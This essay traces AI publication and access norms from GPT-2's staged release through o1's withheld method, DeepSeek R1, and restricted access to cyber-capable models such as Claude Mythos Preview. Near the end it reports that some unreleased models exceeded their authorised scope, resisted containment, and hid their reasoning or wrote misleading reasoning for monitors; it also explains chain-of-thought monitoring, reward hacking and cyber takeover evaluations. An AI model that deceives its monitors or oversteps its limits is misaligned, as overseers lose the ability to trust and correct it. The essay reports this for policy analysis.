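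Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that people who expect much more dangerous systems soon have a reason to develop publication norms early, even if the present system doesn't need them. Given how far AI has advanced since 2019, this is the best argument for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as a rehearsal. But if the public mistakes a rehearsal for a real emergency, people may discount the next warning.

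Clark later grew more cautious about acting on predictions. In reflections on GPT-2 quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and added that governments seldom return the powers they are given. He stood by the original recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects on society more systematically.

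The episode also shows how quickly a restriction based on cost loses its effect. Karpathy's $672 is about one seventy-fourth of what the students estimated five years earlier. Willison reported that by May 2024 it took 90 minutes and $20 to reproduce the smallest GPT-2, the only version OpenAI initially released. A laboratory that withholds weights and relies on the cost of training to limit who can reproduce the model has to expect more people to be able to afford it each year, even if the laboratory never publishes anything else.

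### The search for publication norms

OpenAI had acted without any agreed procedure. Whittlestone and Ovadya wrote that, besides a range of release options, a field needs to know when to use each one, how to decide, who takes part, and who manages and pays for it all. They noted that biology has specialist organisations that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has centres that handle sensitive reports, but AI had nothing comparable. They also wanted AI researchers to assess misuse together with outside experts, such as specialists in misinformation.

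Zellers (2019), in *Why We Released Grover*, sketched a procedure in which researchers would study the code of a smaller model and reviewers would then vote on whether to release the weights of the larger one. He admitted it was imperfect. Reviewers who can judge an algorithm may know little about fraud, and if they wrongly vote for release, nobody can recall the weights.

Another weakness of OpenAI's experiment was that the company chose its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who receives early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over a critical report.

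Staged release also depends on keeping the later stages secure. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

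The Partnership on AI, an association of companies, universities and charities that included OpenAI, worked on publication norms from 2019 and issued recommendations in 2021. It asked research leaders to consider harmful consequences early in a project and conferences to set up a separate review for risky papers. Its research director, Peter Eckersley, had called the GPT-2 release "a useful experiment" because the debate showed how many details a laboratory has to get right.

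In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, and allowed reviewers to refer papers to specialists in ethics. The next year it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected and analysed the 2020 statements, and concluded that such a requirement needs clearer guidance and better incentives. Authors also write these statements at the end of a project, when they have strong reasons to want the paper published.

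Stricter conference rules would not have changed what happened with GPT-2, because OpenAI announced the model on its own website and the Brown students published theirs in a blog post with a link to the weights. A conference can deny authors prestige, which matters a lot to a doctoral student but much less to a company or to someone who wants to prove a point.

### The five questions

OpenAI restricted only what it published about GPT-2, and the paper was public from the first day. OpenAI and other developers continued to build language models.

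More than five groups could do the same work within six months, and OpenAI knew of them only because it had talked with them. It said such conversations were awkward because they concerned unreleased systems and it was often unclear whom to contact. These difficulties are a practical obstacle to any agreement among laboratories, even friendly ones.

OpenAI could withhold its own files and bind its partners by contract, but it had no control over anyone else. Others released full-size weights after about six months, and OpenAI released its own after nearly nine.

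Researchers used that time to measure how convincing the text was and how badly detectors worked. This gave the field better evidence than it had in February 2019, but it did not produce a reliable defence. The delay seems to have done little harm beyond some duplicated work and perhaps slower research on detection. The secrecy also kept the Brown students' substitute dataset in use. OpenAI never released its own full dataset, and people downloaded the students' version about 1.2 million times in February 2023.

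## How rivals reproduced an undisclosed reasoning method, 2024 to 2025

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it published a paper explaining how it had built the model. But by 2023 it was selling access to its best model while keeping the method secret. That kind of secrecy mainly hinders rival laboratories. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, gives some idea of how long such a secret lasts.

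### Laboratories stop publishing their methods

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives detailed exam results but omits the model's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method, and the amount of computing used to train it. Other laboratories already knew the techniques it does disclose. GPT-4 is a transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, and OpenAI trained it to predict text and then adjusted it using human feedback.

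OpenAI gave two reasons for the omissions, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", without saying which reason applied to which detail. Fear of misuse doesn't explain well why it withheld the number of chips it used, since that number might help a competitor a lot but is almost useless to a fraudster. However, someone who thinks competition makes laboratories careless could see helping a rival as dangerous in itself. OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

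At Google DeepMind, the motive seems to have been mostly commercial. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI were now held for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-4 on it.

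DeepMind also reportedly held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. It's hard to see how hiding a product's poor results protects the public rather than the product's sales.

Secrecy may also drive researchers away. According to Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work, DeepMind was gaining about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12 (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind's publication rules made it less attractive. But OpenAI, which also keeps its methods secret, gained 5.7 for each departure in 2025, so secrecy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, and they could take what they knew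 with them despite the publication rules.

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. Before answering a question, o1 writes a chain of thought, a long text in which it works through the problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

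OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's reasoning ability to a training technique called reinforcement learning. Graphs in the post showed that o1 became more accurate with more of this training and with more time to think. The post did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or how OpenAI scored the model's attempts.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for example for signs that a model was manipulating someone. Monitoring works only if the developer doesn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and without that training the reasoning may contain things a company wouldn't want customers to read. OpenAI also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Monitoring explains why OpenAI didn't train the reasoning to look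 acceptable, but not why it hid the reasoning from outside researchers. Competition explains that, because a rival could have trained its own model on the raw text.

OpenAI kept its method only partly secret. In its announcement, it published o1-preview's chain of thought on several difficult problems and explained that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first failed. Rivals therefore knew roughly what to aim for and which technique had produced it.

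### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scoring an essay requires judgement, but a simple program can score a mathematics problem by comparing the model's final answer with the known one, and can score code by running tests. With this kind of scoring, nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to imitate.

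Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own base model, which had so far learned only to predict text. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. The program then gave each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm compared it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the comparison teaches the model nothing, so the problems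 have to be of suitable difficulty. (DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.)

The program never grades the reasoning itself. But if checking a step or starting again leads to more right answers, training makes those habits more common. As training went on, the model's responses grew much longer and it used the word "wait" far more often. Its average score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

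DeepSeek did not use another neural network to judge these answers, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes and score highly without improving, a problem called reward hacking. It also left out mathematical proofs, because a program can't easily check them. The method therefore works best in areas such as mathematics and programming, and much less well for tasks such as creative writing.

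The output of this first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the final version, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of tidied-up examples of reasoning. It followed this with reinforcement learning, training on about 800,000 selected examples, and another round of reinforcement learning.

### Two Chinese companies publish in January 2025

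DeepSeek published the R1 paper and the model's weights in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1. An expanded version of the paper later added details of the training data.

| | OpenAI on o1 | DeepSeek on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Algorithm and settings | Withheld | Published |
| How attempts earn rewards | Withheld | Published |
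| Training problems | Withheld | Described, with numbers of each kind |
| Raw reasoning | A few examples | Visible to anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | Withheld | Published |

According to the developers' own figures, R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on the AIME (79.8% against 74.4%) and lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 77.3%). The two companies may have tested their models differently, so these small differences are weak evidence of which model was better, but R1 clearly performed in the same range.

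That month Moonshot, another Chinese company, also published how it had trained a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, with reinforcement learning, but it did not release the weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot published too close together for either to have learned the method from the other's paper. This resembles multiple discovery, except that both companies had seen OpenAI's announcement.

The four months are counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier, so its real lead was longer. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, a private copy existed long before the first public one.

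Open-weight models took longer to match GPT-4 than to match o1. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before the first, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. The difference probably has much to do with computing, because a secret technique is easier to reproduce when rivals can apply it to models they have already built. Matching GPT-4 required an enormous new training run, while DeepSeek could match o1 by adding reinforcement learning to a base model it already had. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the base model accounted for about four fifths of the computing that went into R1.

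### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. In this technique, usually called distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate answers collected from a stronger one. If distillation explains R1, the episode shows little about how quickly rivals can rediscover a secret method.

Distillation works, as DeepSeek showed by using R1's output to train smaller models made by Alibaba. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, close to R1's own score, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI calculates that the training took only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might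 amount to 100 billion tokens.

Other evidence comes from comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results could mean that DeepSeek first trained on text from OpenAI's models and later switched to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on text from DeepSeek's.

Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately include synthetic text from OpenAI in the final phase of training. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They say R1-Zero produced the examples of reasoning, which people and another DeepSeek model then edited.

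DeepSeek has an obvious interest in having this account believed, and outsiders can't check it because the company did not release its training data. Still, copying is a poor explanation for the method itself. OpenAI's customers could see o1's raw reasoning only in the published examples, so they could not have collected it in bulk. R1-Zero also received only problems and scores during reinforcement learning, without worked solutions.

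Copying could still have helped DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues think reinforcement learning succeeded partly because the base model's training text already included a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning, so the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that text may have come from OpenAI's models. So even if DeepSeek worked out the method itself, R1 may owe part of its ability to OpenAI.

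Epoch AI estimates more broadly that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and that it doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. A company that keeps its methods secret still reveals some of its model's ability in every answer it sells. The most direct remedy is to restrict who can use the model, but this also reduces revenue.

### Announcing that something works

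Bostrom's idea hazard applies here, because rivals learned from o1 that the approach would repay their effort. Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 million on a technique that will be worth $30 million if it works. If the laboratory puts the chance of success at 20%, the project is worth $6 million on average, and it should decline. Once a competitor has shown that the technique works, the chance that it can be done is close to 100%, and the same project is worth nearly $30 million. The rival still has to find the details, but it can now justify paying people to look for them. (The amounts are invented.)

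Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and gives an example from biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of the design. On a standard measure, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

Selling a reasoning model shows that such models are possible, but OpenAI chose to reveal more. It could have launched o1 without mentioning reinforcement learning or publishing graphs that showed further training would help. It is unclear how much longer the method would then have stayed secret, because DeepSeek was already well prepared. In early 2024, before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek's researchers had published the algorithm that compares groups of attempts, and the company released its base model that December. DeepSeek might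 have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, though perhaps later or with less funding.

### How far open-weight models lag

R1 is a single case. Epoch AI has estimated the usual lag by comparing open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Its latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models lag by an average of four months.

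The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Each day's lag is the time since that date, and Epoch AI averaged the daily lags.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. That was between the scores of two closed models from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 149.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. By these scores, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind comparable closed models.

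These scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a generous test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag grew to six months.

The real lag may be longer still. Developers seem to tune open-weight models more heavily for public benchmarks, and these models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some testers reach open models through outside services that may make the models perform worse. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so Epoch AI can't include those in the comparison. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's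 *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Benchmarks may also make a copy look more useful than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think open-weight models released in the summer of 2026, after the period that Epoch AI's general estimate covers, can do many of the same programming tasks as the closed models that companies pay for.

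These figures reflect more than the effect of secrecy, because open-weight developers also have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if every laboratory published its methods, the developers with fewer chips would still need months to train their next models.

### What secrecy cost outside researchers

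In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison was frustrated that developers who used o1 paid for its reasoning but could not read it. The lack of access was more serious for safety researchers. OpenAI hoped to monitor models through their chain of thought, but acknowledged that this requires the text to be legible and faithful to how the model actually reaches its answer. Researchers outside the company could not test this properly on o1 with only a summary and a few selected examples.

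Outsiders also had to trust OpenAI's checks on its own results. OpenAI found that parts of one benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it rightly left that benchmark out of its report. But nobody else could look for similar errors, because OpenAI had not described the dataset. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish the weaknesses of Google's models is worse for safety, since customers and regulators need to know about those weaknesses.

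R1's release let outside researchers, and everyone else, read a capable reasoning model's whole chain of thought and study its weights. Guo and colleagues warn that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that further training could remove the model's safeguards. A developer could avoid much of this trade-off between research access and misuse by showing raw reasoning to vetted researchers without releasing the weights.

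### The five questions

OpenAI withheld o1's training method, its weights and most of its raw reasoning. It did not restrain the research or the deployment.

At least two other companies could do the same work within about four months, and Epoch AI writes that several laboratories followed o1 within months. Because all of them needed a strong base model and many chips, they were far fewer than the people who could read a paper.

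OpenAI could enforce secrecy only on its own staff and customers. DeepSeek had no reason to keep OpenAI's secret, and its openness influenced other developers. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it released the weights of its own models. Other developers have become less open. Alibaba, for example, publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed.

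The method stayed out of print for about four months, and rivals may have had it sooner.

OpenAI used its lead to build o3, a better model than o1, and announced it before R1 appeared. Its competitors spent money rediscovering something OpenAI already knew, and safety researchers waited until January for a comparable model they could examine in full.

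## Restricted access to dangerous models and data, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI kept o1's method from its rivals, but anyone who paid could use the model. If a model can break into computers, its developer also has to worry that customers could misuse it.

One answer is structured access, described in *Structured Access* (2022) by Toby Shevlane, who also co-wrote the offence-defence framework. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people send it requests, so the developer can decide who uses the model and for what, watch for misuse, and withdraw access. The developer also has to stop users from altering or reconstructing the model, so Shevlane prefers cloud services to software that people run on their own machines. He thought the debate over publication norms had focused on AI as information to share or withhold, when people can also use it as a tool without having a copy of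 it.

Redaction removes details for every reader, including those with a good reason to want them. Staged release eventually gives everyone a copy that nobody can take back. Structured access lets a developer give a bank's security team more access than it gives the public, and change that access later.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards, which were already common, block the same requests for everyone. They are milder than the arrangements in this section, which treat some people differently from others.

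### Data on AI-designed proteins

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that this software could miss some harmful proteins after AI tools had redesigned them (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they helped the software's developers improve it. The improved software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work, so the data remained sensitive.

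Redaction had failed for the bird flu papers because nobody had a way to give the redacted details to the people who needed them. This time the authors arranged a way to do that before publication. *Science* published the paper, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, took charge of the sensitive data and code.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, explains the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by the harm it could do, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can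 release material that no longer needs protection, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue.

Microsoft therefore does not choose who may check its work, whereas OpenAI chose the outside examiners of GPT-2. IBBIS is not fully independent, however, because one of the paper's authors worked there. The control is also weaker than what Shevlane had in mind, because approved researchers receive files and IBBIS cannot take back a copy. That may be good enough for a dataset that a few specialists want, but it would not be for a model that thousands of people want to use every day.

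### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic judged that it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

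Skill at finding flaws is equally useful to people who repair them and people who exploit them. Anthropic could not yet reliably block exploitation without also blocking repair, so it chose who could use the model. This was much closer to ordinary practice in computer security than the staged release of GPT-2 had been, because the first people to receive the model could fix the flaws.

### What defenders did with the time

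By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

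Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table follows the flaws that it or the model rated high or critical.

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had assessed them | 1,752 |
| The assessors found a real flaw | 1,587 |
| The assessors agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the software's maintainers | 530 |
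| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

(The 530 include some that Anthropic reported without a human assessment, because the maintainers had asked for them.)

Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported had been patched. The usual deadline for a repair is 90 days, so it was still early, and some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch.

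The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He is right about the open-source figures. The partners probably did better, as Mozilla did, because a company can patch its own code without waiting for a volunteer. Companies using an ordinary Claude model had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had been patched, which would be the best measure of what the head start achieved.

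There is good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws. For many of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. This will eventually answer part of Schneier's complaint, though it can't show that the totals are right.

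Software flaws are usually good candidates for disclosure because they can be patched quickly. But Mythos Preview made flaws far easier to find, while people still had to check, report and repair them. Defenders therefore needed a longer head start than they would have for a handful of flaws.

### A rival catches up in about three weeks

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it expected another company to release a model with similar cyber capabilities in 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

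The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

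On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 and was the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network.

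Ten attempts are too few for a close comparison. A model that succeeds three times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate between 7% and 65%. The 23 days are also counted from the public announcement, and some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. Even so, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this test was much shorter than the six months the company had given as a minimum.

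Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, since GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. Schneier flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic concedes that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding the subtlest ones and at exploiting them. AISI's test supports the narrower claim that Mythos Preview was the first model able to complete a long attack, an ability that is still dangerous if a second model has it too.

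OpenAI also restricted this ability in GPT-5.5, putting strict safeguards on the public version and offering a more permissive one to vetted defenders. Anthropic had lost its exclusive lead after 23 days, but an attacker still had to get past one company's restrictions or the other's.

### How far behind the open-weight models were

Access restrictions matter less once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody can supervise its use or withdraw it. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare.

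AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate rests on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Open-weight model | Test | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
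| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than the range of 4 to 7 months suggests. It did not match Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was new. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has 70 of them and only a few networks.

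If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November 2026, but AISI warns against using the estimate this way. Neither open-weight model had reproduced the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and nobody knew whether later open-weight models would take longer to do so.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in 1 of 10 attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights.

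On average, though, Kimi K3 reached only step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By that measure it was close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months old, and well short of Mythos Preview. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

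An unreliable model can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the test network has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block later ones.

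### From using the model to receiving its results

In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new organisations were in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and nobody can vet that many as carefully as the first 50 partners.

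One solution is to give people the model's results without letting them instruct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how, from 21 August, business customers could use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to scan their own code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot ask the model to write an attack, and a person has to approve each patch. This takes Shevlane's arm's-length principle further than the original programme did, and it suits tasks whose results people can check.

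Professionals who need to work with the model directly can apply to one of three tiers, which Anthropic introduced on 6 October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 |
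| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove their identity and describe their work. Those seeking the higher tiers must also provide evidence of their expertise and have stricter security. Anthropic normally keeps records of participants' activity to check for misuse. It aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, and reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

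### Astra's restricted functions

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Selected organisations got access first, starting on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

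When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it also withheld the model's harmless capabilities. Restricting only the dangerous functions avoids that loss, but the public then uses the same underlying model as the testers, and software has to distinguish acceptable requests from dangerous ones. This is especially hard in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask the same question.

On 2 June, Anthropic said that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. Later that month it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public, but blocked cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. A broad block is easier to build than a precise one, but it also stops defenders, who then have to apply for special access.

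### Models that the companies did not release at all

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Structured access assumes that the danger comes from the user, but vetting customers does little about a model that exceeds its instructions, because an honest customer could still cause harm by using it.

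Mills's report of 24 November, on models that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees thought too dangerous to release, also raised concerns about control. Her sources said that the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Such behaviour makes monitoring a model's chain of thought less useful.

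Both companies replied that safety measures might slow them down. Anthropic added that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't repeat the tests, but in the replies Axios printed, neither company disputed that such models exist or that the companies have trouble controlling them.

Some of the people Mills describes want the companies to keep their best models private and sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. In early examples, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematics suits this arrangement because other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the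 model, whereas business advice would be much harder to check.

### Who holds the power and who gets the protection

Restricting access gives the developer a great deal of power. Many of Anthropic's first partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and they received a model that was better than its predecessors at general programming as well as security, while smaller competitors had to wait. Even a careful company may be the wrong body to make such choices, because it also sells the product.

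The American government also influences these choices. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House urged Anthropic in the spring not to widen access to Mythos. According to a notice from Anthropic, the government at one point issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This influence gives the American public some check on the company, but foreign hospitals and banks have no say in American elections. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be better placed to run such projects. An independent custodian has held the protein data from the start, though handing over a dataset is much easier for its owner than handing over a model worth billions of dollars.

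Unequal access leads to unequal protection, but shared software narrows the gap. When an organisation with access repairs the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, everyone who installs the update is safer. Organisations whose software is not maintained by anyone with access, such as a hospital with an old custom-built system, are left out. Those that install updates slowly may be worse off for a while, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes.

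Someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 could run the model without Anthropic's restrictions, and the theft would be as irreversible as a public release. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022 while its developer was still limiting access. Anthropic requires approved users to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and people in the higher tiers to work on devices that their organisation controls. These rules protect customers' accounts but not the weights, which depend on the developer's own security. Rivals can also train on a model's answers without stealing anything, though a service that returns only patches gives them less to copy.

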